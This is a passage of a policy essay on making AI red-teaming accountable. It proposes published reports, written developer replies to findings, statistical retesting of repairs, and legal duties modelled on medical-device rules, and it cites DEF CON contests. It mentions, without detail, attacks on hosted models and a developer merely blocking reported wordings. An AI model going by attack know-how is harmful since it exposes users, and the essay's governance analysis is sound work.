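A fixed publication date would have prevented what happened to the CAMLIS report. Feffer and colleagues recommend that every report cover at least the resources the exercise used, whether it met its goals, what repairs followed and what other tests the model had been through. The main danger of publishing is helping attackers, so the publisher could describe each flaw and give its failure rate but hold back prompts that still work. Organisers will struggle to budget for that editing because none of the six exercises disclosed its full cost.

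The developer would have to respond to each serious finding by saying that it had fixed the problem, would fix it by a certain date, or would not fix it, giving a reason in that case. Organisers can group similar findings so that companies don't have to answer thousands of them separately. The DEF CON judges accepted 2,702 conversations in 2023. Grouping these by challenge would have required at most 21 replies from each company, and fewer if the duty covered only serious harms.

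The larger drawback is that a written reply proves the company knew about a flaw, and somebody harmed by the flaw later could use it in court. Company lawyers will therefore push for vague answers, so the form should require a clear decision. For disputed harms such as stereotypes, a reasoned disagreement would be an acceptable answer. The outside body would have to define "serious" in advance, or the two sides would argue about it after every test.

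Without a retest, a developer could block only the exact wording that testers reported and call the problem solved. Suppose an attack worked in one attempt out of ten before the repair. If testers then make 300 new, independent attempts, drawn at random from many versions of the attack, and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%. They would also need to check that the model still answers harmless requests. Retesting might take a few testers several days for each flaw, and the developer would have to keep the repaired version available and unchanged during that time.

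Even together, these terms wouldn't give the public a veto. A developer could refuse in its reply to fix a dangerous flaw, fail the retest and keep selling the model. But everyone would know, so the company would find it much harder to present the test as proof of safety. Tech Policy Press' *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* argues that red teaming must be used alongside audits, impact assessments and incident reporting. The published replies would give auditors and regulators something specific to check.

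### What if companies refuse?

Companies might decline to take part on these terms. They lost interest in the first DEF CON contest before anyone had asked them to fix anything, and the final agreement included anonymity and a delay. The event would probably not have taken place with all four terms. The companies most likely to refuse are those with the most to hide, so a strict voluntary test could examine only the most careful developers.

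Organisers could introduce the terms in stages, starting with the written response because it needs little new organisation and leaves the company free to disagree. Large customers, such as a health service or defence ministry, could go further by refusing to buy a model until its developer had answered the findings and passed a retest. They could also publish the results for other buyers.

Testers can also impose part of the arrangement without the company's consent. They can attack a product that is on sale, send the developer their findings with a deadline, and publish its reply or report that it didn't send one. For hosted models they would need a safe harbour, since OpenAI's response to the training-data attack shows that a company can fix a flaw and forbid the test that found it. This approach wouldn't work for unreleased models, which outsiders can't reach.

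Only a law could bind every developer. Cattell, writing in DEF CON Franklin's almanack, suggests medical devices as a model. According to Cattell, American rules require loosely defined "best efforts" from manufacturers before release but set detailed requirements for handling reports of flaws afterwards. A similar rule for AI could let developers choose how to red team their models, and whether to host a public contest, but require them to respond to outsiders' findings by a deadline.
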